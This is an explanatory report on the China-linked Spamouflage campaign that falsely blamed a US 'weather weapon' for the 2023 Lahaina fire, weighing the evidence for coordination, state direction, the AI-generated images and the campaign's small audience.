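# The China-linked campaign that blamed a US "weather weapon" for the 2023 Maui fires

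## What was the campaign, and how did it come to light?

In August 2023, days after a wildfire destroyed the town of Lahaina on the Hawaiian island of Maui, fake social media accounts began to claim that the US military had started the fire with a secret "weather weapon". The posts appeared in dozens of languages, and some carried AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and houses. Researchers call this an influence operation, which is an organised effort to sway public opinion. This one was covert, because the accounts hid who ran them.

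Microsoft attributes the campaign to an actor it calls Storm-1376, more commonly known as Spamouflage. Spamouflage is a large network of fake accounts that has promoted Chinese government positions since at least 2019. The research firm Graphika coined the name because the accounts padded their political posts with spam. The network relies on posting in large volumes and tends to react to the news, especially events that show the United States in a bad light. According to Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024), its operations span more than 175 websites and 58 languages.

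### The fire

The fire broke out on 8 August 2023 and killed 102 people, making it the deadliest US wildfire in more than a century, according to *How Lahaina is recovering 3 years after the devastating fires* (Sy, 2026). There was no official finding on its cause for over a year, so everyone who investigated the campaign in 2023 wrote without one. They also used a death toll of about 115, which officials later lowered.

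The Maui Fire Department published its findings on 2 October 2024. According to Maui Now's *Lahaina wildfire ruled ‘accidental,’ caused by downed power line*, the fire chief, Brad Ventura, described a single fire in two phases. At 6:34 in the morning, broken power lines that had been re-energized ignited overgrown vegetation beside a road above the town. Crews spent nearly eight hours there, saw no flame or smoke for the last few hours, and left at 2:18 in the afternoon. At 2:52 the fire flared up again in a gully next to the burnt ground, and severe wind drove it into Lahaina. Investigators could not determine how smouldering material had reached the gully. They thought the wind had most likely carried it there, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deadly Maui fire sparked by earlier blaze believed to have been extinguished* (2024), they could not rule out a bulldozer that had been cutting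 a firebreak.

The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which wrote an appendix to the department's report, considered whether someone had lit the morning fire on purpose. ATF's *Fire Scene Examination* (2024) ruled this out. Witnesses had filmed a live power line touching the ground, and investigators found fulgurites, the glassy lumps that form where a strong current passes through soil. They judged this evidence inconsistent with a deliberate human act and classed the fire as accidental.

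Suspicion had fallen on the power lines long before that. Wang and Xu (2023), in *Pro-China Disinformation Campaign Claims US Started Maui Fires*, already cited security footage of toppling lines and Maui County's lawsuit against the electricity company. Wang and Xu work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, and their article is one of the two fullest descriptions of what the fake accounts posted. The other is *Converging Narratives on Hawaii Wildfires Advance Different Influencers’ Objectives* (2023), by the research division of Recorded Future, a cybersecurity company in Massachusetts.

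### The story in the posts

The posts claimed that a scientist had left the US military and, out of a guilty conscience, told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, about a secret weapon that manipulates nature. According to Gizmodo's *Salacious Chinese Disinformation Campaign Blames Maui Fires on Deadly American ‘Weather Weapon’*, the posts said the weapon could cause floods, volcanic eruptions, extreme storms and fire. The versions that Recorded Future collected also claimed that MI6 had found the scientist's information to be of "high credibility and authenticity", and that Washington meant to use the weapon against Russia, "big eastern countries" and "anti-American countries in the Middle East".

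The story claimed that MI6 had suddenly issued a statement revealing that the Hawaii wildfire was "just a 'weather weapon' attack experiment". It said the US military had chosen Maui for the test partly because it also wanted to "requisition land there to expand its military base".

There was no such statement. Wang and Xu searched for a credible report of one and found none, and MI6 did not answer their three emails. No known weapon produces natural disasters. The closest real technology is cloud seeding, which can increase rainfall.

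Recorded Future traced the claim about an American weather weapon back to July 2021, when Chinese social media users blamed the US and Taiwanese governments for Typhoon In-Fa and the deadly floods in Henan province. The land-grab claim had a closer model, since American conspiracy theorists were already saying that a laser had burned Lahaina to clear people off their property.

### How it spread

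The earliest post Wang and Xu found went up on 14 August 2023, six days after the fire, on the Chinese platform 163.com. Its author, a user in Gansu province with the screen name "Hearing Cicada Chirping from Time to Time", regularly criticised China's rivals and had earlier published an article suggesting that the United States created COVID-19. At least two days passed before the story appeared in other languages, and then it appeared in many at once, including English, Korean, Russian, Maltese, Malagasy and Marathi.

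The text hardly varied. Recorded Future described it as identical content that the operators had machine-translated, and one of the Korean articles still had untranslated Chinese at the bottom. Many copies also contained a stray string, "starter2023-08-14 18:53". Wang and Xu took this for a timestamp, a sign that the accounts were all copying one article published at 6:53 pm on 14 August. They could not find that article. The 163.com post is therefore the earliest known version, but it may itself be a copy.

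The accounts posted on large platforms, including Facebook, X, YouTube and Reddit, and on sites where few people would look for news about a fire, such as Tripadvisor, the story-writing site Wattpad and the humour site 9Gag. One copy appeared on a forum for ethnic Chinese in Canada and another on a similar forum in California. To attract attention, the accounts added the hashtags #weatherweapon and #meteorologicalweapon, and some reposted one another's posts.

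The campaign also used a TikTok video from late May 2023, more than two months before the Maui fire. In it, the user the_paranormal_chic talks about an explosion in Chile that viewers had shared as a laser attack on buildings. By 14 August, the Associated Press had established that the explosion came from a failing electrical transformer and that people were already using the clip to spread theories about Maui. On 23 August, a campaign YouTube account under the name "Kayla Green" posted the video with a title about MI6 and a Hawaiian conspiracy.

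### Who reported it, and when

Recorded Future published first, on 30 August 2023. At about the same time, Meta, the owner of Facebook, acted against a Chinese campaign called Spamouflage. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that it was the largest covert operation of its kind across several platforms that Meta knew of. Meta later told Gizmodo that the Facebook accounts in NewsGuard's findings also belonged to Spamouflage.

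The campaign became widely known on 11 September, when NewsGuard published Wang and Xu's article and the New York Times published *China Sows Disinformation About Hawaii Fires Using New Techniques* (Sanger and Myers, 2023). NewsGuard had first circulated its findings in a briefing for clients. The Times article used material from Microsoft, including the AI-generated pictures. Facebook, Tumblr, YouTube, Medium and Reddit appear to have removed accounts that NewsGuard had flagged to them. Microsoft published its own account in April 2024.

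The three teams that examined the posts arrived at different numbers:

| Who counted | Published | Accounts | Platforms | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | 30 August 2023 | no figure | dozens | over 25 |
| Wang and Xu (NewsGuard) | 11 September 2023 | 85 | 14 | 15 besides Chinese |
| Microsoft | April 2024 | no figure | dozens of websites and platforms | at least 31 |

These are three samples of one campaign. Each team counted what it had found, so the differences between the samples do not show that the campaign grew. Wang and Xu's list omits Igbo, Odia and Guarani, which Sanger and Myers name among Microsoft's 31 languages. It also omits Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists where the same wording appeared. The 85 accounts are probably a fraction of the total. Microsoft counted more than 1,800 accounts in another Chinese campaign, against the Spanish human rights group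 Safeguard Defenders.

A later summary, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese operatives use AI to spread conspiratorial narratives about Hawaii wildfires*, combines NewsGuard's 85 accounts with Microsoft's 31 languages, although neither team observed that combination, and credits Microsoft with discovering the campaign. The language counts are also weak evidence of the campaign's ambition or audience, because machine translation makes the thirty-first version of a text about as easy to produce as the second.

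### What each account rests on

Sanger and Myers wrote that researchers from Microsoft, Recorded Future, NewsGuard, the RAND Corporation and the University of Maryland had identified the Chinese campaign. A photo caption in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of their article, *China sows disinformation about Maui fires using new techniques*, went further by stating that all five organisations had concluded that China was behind it, although NewsGuard had said that it could not determine whether the Chinese government was directly involved.

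Microsoft, Recorded Future and NewsGuard are the only organizations known to have studied the Chinese posts. Sanger and Myers's article also cites William Marcellino of RAND, a policy research institute, who co-wrote a report on what AI will do for influence operations in general. He spoke of "alignment" between Chinese and Russian messaging, but the article attributes no finding about the weather-weapon posts to RAND.

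The Maryland researcher, Caroline Amy Orr Bueno, tracked a different message, "Hawaii, not Ukraine", which turned the disaster into an argument against US military aid to Ukraine. It spread on Twitter from 9 August through right-wing accounts to Russian state media. Sanger and Myers call this a coordinated Russian campaign, but Orr Bueno titled her own Weaponized Spaces post *Russia amplifies right-wing influence campaign to undermine support for Ukraine*, which gives Russia a narrower role.

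Microsoft's evidence is the hardest to trace. On 7 September 2023, four days before the Times article, the company released a public report on East Asia, which drew headlines such as Axios' *China has started using AI in influence operations, Microsoft says* (2023). That report, *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (2023), does not mention Maui or Hawaii, so it was not where the Maui pictures came to light. Its chapter on influence operations describes AI images that suspected Chinese accounts had posted since about March of that year, but the example it gives is a Statue of Liberty with too many fingers. The first page is dated both "August 8, 2023" and "September 2023". If Microsoft finished the text on the earlier date, the fire came too late to be included.

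Yet Sanger and Myers quote a Microsoft report on this subject: "These specific A.I.-generated images appear to be exclusively used" by the accounts in the campaign. They must have had a different document. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was due to present some of the company's findings to Congress the next day, and the quotation may come from material for his presentation, but the article does not identify the document.

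Microsoft's April 2024 account consists of a short paragraph and a captioned picture of the posts. The paragraph's single endnote cites only the Times article, which in turn refers to an unidentified Microsoft document. That does not make the finding wrong, since Microsoft did the analysis and may cite press coverage of it. But for the AI-generated pictures and the 31 languages, Microsoft and the Times amount to one source. Neither Recorded Future nor Wang and Xu mentioned AI-generated pictures.

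The evidence that the false story circulated is stronger. Recorded Future linked to archived copies of some of the posts, and Wang and Xu described the same MI6 tale, hashtag and Chilean explosion. Microsoft did not provide similar links for the Maui campaign, although its April 2024 report gave archived pages for two other Storm-1376 campaigns, one aimed at South Korea and one about a train derailment in Kentucky.

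## How strong is the evidence that the Chinese state was behind it?

To say that China was behind the posts is to claim that the accounts acted together, that they belonged to Spamouflage, and that the Chinese state directed them. The evidence that they acted together is very strong. The evidence linking them to Spamouflage is good, though much of it comes from companies that have not published their data. Nobody has published direct evidence that an official ordered or approved the Maui posts, so investigators infer state direction from what they know about Spamouflage as a whole.

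### Coordination and origin

Identical text does not prove coordination, since strangers could have copied a popular article, including its stray timestamp. It is harder to explain how the accounts behaved as the work of strangers. Wang and Xu found a Korean tweet about MI6 that had no likes but 341 reposts, all from Arabic-language accounts. Most of its more than 90 replies were irrelevant compliments such as "You really look gorgeous". The accounts in the campaign had similarly generic names and profile pictures, and many posted only material that suited the Chinese government.

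Several clues suggest that Chinese speakers started the campaign. The Chinese versions of the story came first and read more fluently than the rest, and one translation still had Chinese in it. The accounts also targeted Chinese dissidents, the November 2022 protests in China against COVID-19 restrictions, and Japan's release of treated radioactive water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. One Quora user, "Anken Zvi", posted the Maui story in Korean and answered strangers' questions about relationships, Christianity and technical problems with unrelated attacks on the United States and on two Chinese dissidents, Guo Wengui and "Teacher Li".

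These targets are better evidence of state involvement than the language is. A fluent Chinese original could have been written in Taipei or Vancouver as easily as in Beijing, but far fewer people have a reason to denounce Teacher Li in reply to a question about Christianity. A private nationalist might still do so, and Wang and Xu said only that Chinese speakers appeared to have launched the campaign.

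It is also possible that the network did not write the story. The US-funded broadcaster Voice of America reported in *China Boosts Anti-US Conspiracy Theory About Maui Fire* that several bloggers on Baidu had published identically worded posts, starting on or around 14 August. Ten days later, an article on the portal Sohu credited MI6 with "months of investigation", although the fire had started only 16 days earlier. Nobody has publicly tied these writers, or the 163.com user, to the fake accounts abroad. One of them may have made up the story to attract readers, and the network may then have translated it.

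### The link to Spamouflage

Meta's evidence matters most, because a platform can see data about its users that outside researchers cannot. Meta told Wang and Xu that some of the Facebook accounts they had found belonged to a spam operation from China that it had monitored since 2019. It later called this operation Spamouflage in an email to Gizmodo. Reddit said the accounts on its site showed patterns of behaviour associated with the same operation, which is weaker evidence because others can copy behaviour.

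Medium confirmed only that the accounts broke its rules on misinformation and inauthentic activity. The other eleven platforms, including X and YouTube, did not answer Wang and Xu's questions on the record. The apparent removals of accounts are weak evidence of state involvement, because a platform can delete a fake account without knowing who runs it.

Recorded Future made the connection by finding that several accounts spreading the weather-weapon story had taken part in earlier operations against the US government and were using the same techniques, such as putting text inside videos. Its Maui report does not name the network behind those operations. *Empire Dragon Accelerates Covert Information Operations, Converges with Russian Narratives* (2023), a longer study the company published the same day, names a network and describes it in nearly the same words as the Maui report.

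That introduces a problem with names. Graphika has tracked Spamouflage since 2019, and the security company Mandiant has tracked a campaign it calls Dragonbridge since the same year. Recorded Future dates Empire Dragon to early 2021. Microsoft's Storm-1376, also known as Taizi Flood, is a further label. Microsoft treats Storm-1376, Spamouflage and Dragonbridge as one actor. Recorded Future was more cautious: it saw significant overlap between Empire Dragon and Dragonbridge, but only "limited overlap" with Graphika's Spamouflage. (Its summary also swaps the owners of the two names, crediting Spamouflage to Mandiant and Dragonbridge to Graphika.)

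The labels "Empire Dragon" and "Spamouflage" can cover different activity. Recorded Future found Empire Dragon accounts taking part in a campaign about Nancy Pelosi's August 2022 visit to Taiwan. Graphika found only "limited connections to the Spamouflage network" in the same campaign and left it unattributed.

Treating the names as equivalent is therefore a judgement. The best support for it is Meta's announcement of 29 August 2023, *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, in which Rosen wrote that Meta had for the first time tied separate clusters of activity together and confirmed that they were one operation. Meta has the internal data to determine this, and it seems reasonable to accept its conclusion. But the reused accounts that Recorded Future found link the campaign to Empire Dragon, and they link it to Spamouflage only if one accepts that the two are the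 same. Meta's identification of the Facebook accounts does not depend on that assumption.

Canada's foreign ministry also linked the Maui posts to Spamouflage. Global Affairs Canada's *Probable PRC “Spamouflage” campaign targets dozens of Canadian Members of Parliament* said that bot networks that had left thousands of comments on politicians' accounts had also spread the weather-weapon claim. This may not be independent confirmation. The ministry's disinformation unit, Rapid Response Mechanism Canada, wrote an internal report, *Probable PRC “Spamouflage” Campaign Targets Dozens of Canadian MPs in Disinformation Campaign* (2023), which was later released through a public inquiry. Its only footnote for the Maui claim cites the New York Times. The unit was also in touch with the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center about the same network.

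The Australian Strategic Policy Institute also analysed the Canadian network and likewise reported that the accounts had blamed the US military for the Hawaii fires, according to The Record, a news site owned by Recorded Future.

Global Affairs Canada also wrote that Spamouflage is "a tactic or technique, not an entity", but called it a network in the next sentence. Anyone can use a technique, so if Spamouflage were only that, calling the Maui posts Spamouflage would not identify who made them.

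### State direction

The organisations that examined the posts, and the newspaper that made them widely known, described the state's role in different terms:

| Source | Wording | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Xu | "unable to determine whether the Chinese government was directly involved" | left open |
| Recorded Future | "influence actors aligned with the Chinese government", based in China | "likely" |
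| Global Affairs Canada | part of Spamouflage, which others have "connected" to China | analysis "suggests" |
| Microsoft | an actor "linked" to the Chinese Communist Party | none |
| Sanger and Myers | "the Chinese government mounted a covert campaign" | none |

The word "aligned" describes whose interests the posts served but leaves open who ordered them. Sanger and Myers dropped both "likely" and "aligned" and presented their much stronger wording as Recorded Future's finding. Recorded Future had itself been inconsistent, since elsewhere in the Maui report it called such operations "state-sponsored".

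Microsoft published no evidence for its attribution of the Maui posts. It also did not say how confident it was, though it did for some other attributions. In the same report, for example, it assessed with "moderate confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party ran a group of accounts posing as Americans on X.

Recorded Future published its reasons for placing Empire Dragon in China. The network's posts and account registrations clustered between 8 and 11 a.m. Chinese time, fell off around noon and picked up again from 2 to 5 p.m. They dropped by nearly half at weekends. Western Australia and part of Russia share the time zone, but the pattern suggests paid staff rather than enthusiasts.

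Recorded Future found one case in which the accounts posted French versions of an article before the Chinese original was published. The original appeared six days later in the *Guangming Daily*, a newspaper directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee. The operators must have obtained the text early, perhaps from the newspaper or from the article's author, an academic in Changsha.

All of this comes from ten operations between February 2021 and March 2023, the last of them five months before the fire. One sign of official involvement was also weaker in the Maui case. In an earlier campaign about American hacking, Recorded Future found that official sources and the covert accounts often pushed the same stories at the same time. Recorded Future noted that in August 2023 openly state-run media did not explicitly promote the weather weapon claim. The Party's *Global Times* only drew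 attention to social media critics who doubted the disaster was natural.

### The police connection

The strongest published evidence linking Spamouflage to the Chinese state comes from Meta. In August 2023 the company removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts, and said it had found "links to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". According to The Record's *Chinese law enforcement linked to largest covert influence operation ever discovered*, the operators worked in different parts of China but received their internet access and content instructions centrally. Some shared proxy servers despite being hundreds of miles apart. The operators posted in shifts, with breaks for lunch and supper.

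If the Maui accounts worked under this system of centrally supplied content, someone above the operators probably gave them the weather-weapon story. Meta has not shown that this happened, and Ben Nimmo, then its head of threat intelligence, said that he could not be too specific about the technical indicators behind the police link. Meta's phrase "individuals associated with" law enforcement could cover an officer on duty, a retired one or a supplier. Rapid Response Mechanism Canada overstated Meta's finding when it wrote that Meta had attributed Spamouflage's methods to the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police ministry.

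In April 2023, four months before the fires, the US Department of Justice announced charges against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security who allegedly belonged to a troll farm called the "912 Special Project Working Group". Prosecutors alleged that the officers used fake personas to harass critics of the Chinese Communist Party and spread propaganda, and that several of the group's Facebook accounts shared one device and one internet address.

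Nimmo told The Record that the social media activity in the case was part of Spamouflage. Jack Stubbs of Graphika, working from public data, had only "low confidence" in the connections he could see. The charges are allegations made before the Maui fires, but they describe police officers assigned to do this kind of work. Microsoft later compared the 912 group with accounts that impersonated American voters, though those accounts were more sophisticated than the ones that posted about Maui.

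The most detailed picture of such work comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". According to one, 300 operators worked on influence operations in the user's province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user also described a website that exposed dissidents' personal details, calling it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same unusual phrase is the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is the best public evidence that people close to the police have inside knowledge of Spamouflage's operations.

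One episode dates from August 2023, the month of the Maui fire. The user wrote that the teams had spread fake obituaries of a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and OpenAI found that such obituaries had circulated that month. But OpenAI's case study does not mention Maui. OpenAI did not explain how it had tied the user to law enforcement. It acknowledged that it could not verify everything the user claimed, and people who write status reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate.

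The evidence supports police involvement in Spamouflage much better than it supports a police order to post about Maui. Rapid Response Mechanism Canada made the same inference about the network's operator when it wrote that the campaign against politicians was probably Spamouflage, "suggesting MPS involvement" (the MPS is China's police ministry). The public version referred only to China. In March 2025, Global Affairs Canada reported a second, larger campaign against people in Canada and said that this time its own unit had been able to attribute the activity (*Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second 'Spamouflage' campaign targeting Canada-based Chinese-language commentators*, 2025).

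### China's denial

On 18 September 2023, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, answered a question about the New York Times article. She urged US media to be truthful, objective and neutral, according to Xinhua's *China urges US media to stop spreading disinformation* (2023). VOA quotes her as saying it was "completely unfounded" that "they" had made up or spread disinformation, and that if anyone had, "it would be The New York Times, not them".

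VOA takes "they" to mean Chinese press outlets and social media users. If so, the denial is false, because Chinese users did post the MI6 story, which was untrue. But the quoted words do not address whether the government ran the fake accounts, and VOA's rebuttal does not settle that question.

VOA reported that China's embassy in Canada responded similarly to the Canadian findings, calling Canada "a downright liar". Governments tend to deny covert operations whether or not they run them, so neither statement is much evidence for or against state direction.

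### Contractors and imitators

A private company working for the police would leave much the same traces as a police unit, such as activity during office hours, reused accounts and careless translation. Microsoft notes that South Korea's intelligence service attributed a separate network of pro-Beijing websites to two Chinese public relations firms, Haixun and Haimai. Spamouflage also seems to have bought from commercial suppliers. Meta thought that the network had acquired Facebook pages from spam operators, along with the pages' fake followers from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. Meta also thought that the network's staff may have been trying to meet a production quota.

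OpenAI's description of provincial teams suggests that the police do at least some of the work themselves, but no published evidence shows whether police or contractors produced the Maui posts. This matters for judging Beijing's intentions, because a contractor or a junior team with a quota to fill could have picked up the weather-weapon story without any senior official asking for it.

Unpaid nationalists are a less likely explanation. Recorded Future mentions a post on a Chinese forum claiming that "military bloggers" had run an earlier Empire Dragon operation about biological weapons, but it found nothing else to support this. Imitators could easily have copied the Maui text and hashtags, and they may account for some of the 85 accounts Wang and Xu counted. But to post from accounts the network had already used, they would have had to buy or hijack those accounts. They would also have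 had to mislead Meta, which had been watching the operation for four years.

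## What did the AI-generated images add, and how many people saw the campaign?

Microsoft wrote that AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and houses "frequently" accompanied the posts about the weather weapon. Sanger and Myers reported that the pictures appeared on several platforms, including in a Dutch post on Reddit. There is no evidence that the pictures brought the campaign an audience. The only team that published audience figures found very few views, likes or comments.

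### The pictures

According to the Microsoft document that Sanger and Myers quoted, the pictures "do not appear to be present elsewhere online". If the operators had copied them from a news site, a search for matching images would probably have found the originals. So the operators or a supplier most likely made the pictures for this campaign.

Microsoft has not explained how it decided which accounts belonged to the campaign, which weakens the finding somewhat. If it included accounts because they had posted one of the pictures, the pictures would by definition appear only on the campaign's accounts.

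Microsoft has also not said which image generator the operators used, how many different pictures it found, or how it knew that they were AI-generated. *Incident 565* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the system's developer as unknown. Sanger and Myers wrote only that the pictures "appeared" to come from AI programs, but Microsoft's April 2024 report stated as fact that they did. The examples in that report have "fake" stamped over them, which makes them harder for outsiders to examine.

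Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, came closest to describing a method when he spoke to a Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023. According to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, he said that Microsoft and others had used "AI and other data technologies to identify what people were doing". He seems to have been describing how they found the activity, and he did not explain how anyone had judged the pictures.

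Most image generators in 2023 used a technique called diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to a huge number of captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's written prompt. The model learns what pictures tend to look like but has no explicit rule that hands have five fingers, so generators of that period often got hands, lettering and small repeated details wrong.

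An image generator has fewer chances to make such a mistake with a burning road than with the Statue of Liberty in Microsoft's earlier example, because flames and smoke have no correct shape and the scene needs no hands or text. It therefore matters more how Microsoft identified the Maui pictures as AI-generated.

Sanger and Myers thought the pictures were meant to make the story more plausible, while Microsoft thought they were meant to catch the eye. Microsoft's explanation fits better, because a picture of a burning road is not evidence of a weapon, and nobody doubted that Lahaina had burned. The Chilean video, which the operators could find without AI, made the story more plausible than the pictures did because it seemed to show something striking a neighbourhood.

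The campaign may have used AI-generated images simply because they were convenient. A generator can produce a picture of a dramatic fire in seconds, and nobody can trace it to a photographer. That would fit later case studies. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger while the quality of their content stayed low.

### Were they among the first?

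Sanger and Myers called the posts "among the first to use these new tools" to make a disinformation campaign look authentic. Whether that is right depends on which tools and uses one counts.

Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, before the fires, said that the AI-generated media the firm had previously seen in influence operations consisted of fake faces and misleadingly edited videos. Operators can use the faces as profile photographs for people who do not exist. The faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

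Spamouflage had already used AI-generated video. In late 2022 Graphika found the network promoting two videos from a made-up outlet called "Wolf News". In one, a presenter accused the US government of empty rhetoric about gun violence. The other stressed how much the world economy needed cooperation between China and the United States.

Graphika first thought the presenters were paid actors. A reverse image search then found unrelated marketing videos with the same two people, including an advertisement for freight brokers in which the man introduced himself as an avatar. Both were stock characters, "Jason" and "Anna", on the website of Synthesia, a British company whose subscriptions started at $30 a month. Graphika could therefore name the tool and explain how it had identified it, which Microsoft did not do for the Maui pictures.

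Microsoft had seen AI-generated images from suspected Chinese accounts since about March 2023, before the Maui posts. Many dealt with divisive American subjects such as gun violence, according to Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* (2023).

Chinese operations, including Spamouflage, had therefore used AI before the Maui posts. But unlike these earlier cases, the Maui posts used realistic fake photographs of a disaster that was still in the news, so "among the first" may well be true in this narrower sense.

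Microsoft wrote that the March pictures had "already drawn higher levels of engagement from authentic social media users", but it gave no figures, and the finding did not cover the Maui pictures. Nobody has published a comparison of Maui posts with and without AI-generated pictures.

### How many people saw the posts

Wang and Xu recorded 564 likes, comments and reposts on the campaign's content as of 5 September 2023, an average of about 6.6 for each of the 85 accounts they had found. On platforms that showed view counts, the posts had 40 views in total.

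Even 564 interactions probably overstates the interest from real people. The Korean tweet with no likes had 341 reposts and more than 90 replies, most of them apparently from bots. Wang and Xu did not say whether their total includes this tweet. If it does, the tweet accounted for at least 431 of the interactions, or about three quarters. The other 84 accounts would then have averaged about 1.6 interactions each, and some of those were accounts in the network reposting one another.

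The figure of 40 views is much less informative, and it does not mean that only 40 people saw the campaign. It is smaller than the number of interactions, so it must leave out most of the posts that people or bots interacted with. Many platforms, including Medium and Quora, did not show views.

Wang and Xu's sample was also partial. Microsoft found posts in about twice as many languages as they did, but published no audience figures for those posts. Wang and Xu saw little engagement, but they limited that conclusion to "Western platforms". It is unknown how many people read the story on Chinese sites such as Baidu and Sohu.

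Still, the other evidence is consistent with theirs. None of the Spamouflage videos that Graphika examined had more than 300 views. Sanger and Myers reported early indications that few users had engaged with the most outlandish theories. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) listed the Maui fires among several subjects of Chinese AI content and found "little evidence these efforts have been successful in swaying opinion". Microsoft did not say how it had looked for such evidence, so this is weaker than a finding that nobody changed their mind.

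### The American conspiracy theories

Americans were spreading their own false explanations for the fires, and these reached far more people than the campaign did. The most popular blamed a directed energy weapon, such as a high-energy laser. Conspiracy theorists had made the same claim about the 2018 Camp Fire in California and about fires in three western states in 2020.

On 10 August 2023, two days after the fire, the far-right radio host Stew Peters wrote that only such a weapon could have caused the destruction in Lahaina. Recorded Future found that by the end of the month his post had more than 430,000 views and 1,700 reposts. The reposts alone were about three times the number of interactions Wang and Xu counted for the whole Chinese campaign.

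Other posts got even more views. The Independent reported nearly three million views for a picture of a light beam that another user posted on X the same day. Vice reported that a video supposedly showing the weapon firing at Maui had 10 million views on X before users attached a correction. *Hawaii wildfires stoke climate denial, conspiracy theories* (McCarthy, 2023) reported engagement in the millions for posts about energy weapons and deliberately set fires. These numbers may also include bots, and a view does not mean that someone believed the claim, but the gap is so large that this hardly affects the comparison.

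The American theories also included motives. Some people claimed the government wanted to turn Lahaina into a "smart city" where it could lock residents in. An Instagram video making this claim had 24,000 likes by 14 August, the date of the earliest known post in the Chinese campaign. Others said rich people wanted the land. Neo-Nazis and white supremacists blamed a Jewish conspiracy involving Hawaii's governor, Josh Green. The Star's *Grave peril of digital conspiracy theories* (2024) reported that neo-Nazis, anti-government radicals and supporters of QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement, had helped spread a video of the supposed energy beam.

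### Was there a feedback loop?

Recorded Future thought the Chinese network and American extremists were "likely creating a feedback loop", in which state-sponsored operations amplify American conspiracy theories and the extremists then cite or repost the result. If this happened, the low engagement figures would understate the campaign's influence, because one repost by a popular American account could have reached more people than all 85 accounts Wang and Xu found.

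There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese operators borrowed from Americans. Peters posted about an energy weapon four days before the earliest known version of the MI6 story. People were also using the Chilean video to spread theories about Maui at least nine days before the campaign's known YouTube upload.

As evidence of influence in the other direction, Recorded Future pointed out that American extremists had cited the same footage as the Chinese network. But The Independent reported that the Chilean video had gone viral on TikTok in May and had nearly 10 million views there. Both groups could easily have found it on their own, so the shared footage does not show that either got it from the other.

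An American account that cited the MI6 story or reposted one of the fake accounts would be better evidence, but Recorded Future gave no example. It also left out links to the extremists' posts because of their content, so readers cannot look for an example themselves.

Microsoft found the campaign's pictures only on the campaign's own accounts. This is evidence against a loop, because if American conspiracy theorists had been picking up the campaign's posts, some of them would probably have reused its dramatic pictures of fire. They could have repeated the text without the pictures, but nobody has documented that either. One-way borrowing explains the published evidence at least as well as a loop does.

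### Effects on survivors

Rumours affected people in Lahaina. NPR's *How rumors and conspiracy theories got in the way* (2023) reports that Danilo Andres, whose house survived the fire, described talk that a satellite could "pinpoint" the homes still standing. He said people were moving out of the hotel where the rumour was circulating. Another resident, Chris Arnold, said his children were afraid of a military takeover because of things they had read online.

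NPR also reported that rumours fed residents' fears of losing their land or homes if they stayed away. Some went back to houses in the burn zone within days, although authorities had warned that the air, water and buildings might be unsafe. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publicly denied one false claim, that it might confiscate the property of people who applied for help.

Nothing ties these effects to the Chinese campaign. The satellite rumour resembles the American energy-weapon theory, and none of the residents NPR quoted mentioned MI6 or a weather weapon. The fear of a military takeover is closer to the Chinese story, which said the US military wanted land for a base, but Americans were also making claims about the military. Lahaina's residents also had their own reasons to worry about land, including long-standing pressure from developers.

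Politicians and news outlets sometimes conflated the different sources. In an article listed in the AI Incident Database, Hawaii News Now reported in the headline that a disinformation campaign had slowed the disaster response, and attributed the campaign to both China and Russia in the opening lines. Governor Green complained to Hawaii News Now of "laser beams and heat rays coming from space" when discussing the research, but that is the American theory.

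Smith was more careful at the Senate hearing. He said people who regularly spread Russian propaganda had tried to discourage survivors from seeking official help, and he separately described the Chinese activity as an attempt to persuade "the world". Maui Now's *Hirono highlights spread of disinformation by foreign entities* reports that Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii also named Russia when she described messages telling residents not to sign up with FEMA.

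### A rating on the Breakout Scale

Researchers can seldom measure whether an influence operation changed anyone's mind, so Ben Nimmo devised a scale that rates how far its content spreads. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories:

| Category | What it requires |
|---|---|
| One | The content spreads in one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
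| Three | It spreads in several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Microsoft, Recorded Future and NewsGuard did not publish a rating for the Maui campaign. Category Two is a reasonable estimate because the accounts posted on many platforms, which rules out Category One, but there is little sign that the story spread beyond the network.

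The main argument for Category Three is that the accounts posted in dozens of languages and on forums for ethnic Chinese in Canada and California. But posting to a community does not show that its members passed the story on, and the Arabic-language accounts that shared the Korean tweet do not look like a real community. The Chinese bloggers are harder to dismiss. If they were ordinary users who picked up the story from the network, the campaign would belong in Category Three. If one of them invented the story and the network copied it, their posts are not evidence that the campaign spread beyond its own accounts.

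The New York Times and other outlets covered the campaign, but they exposed the story as false, so counting their articles as amplification and moving the campaign to Category Four would be misleading. Moving it to Category Six because of Smith's testimony would be misleading for the same reason.

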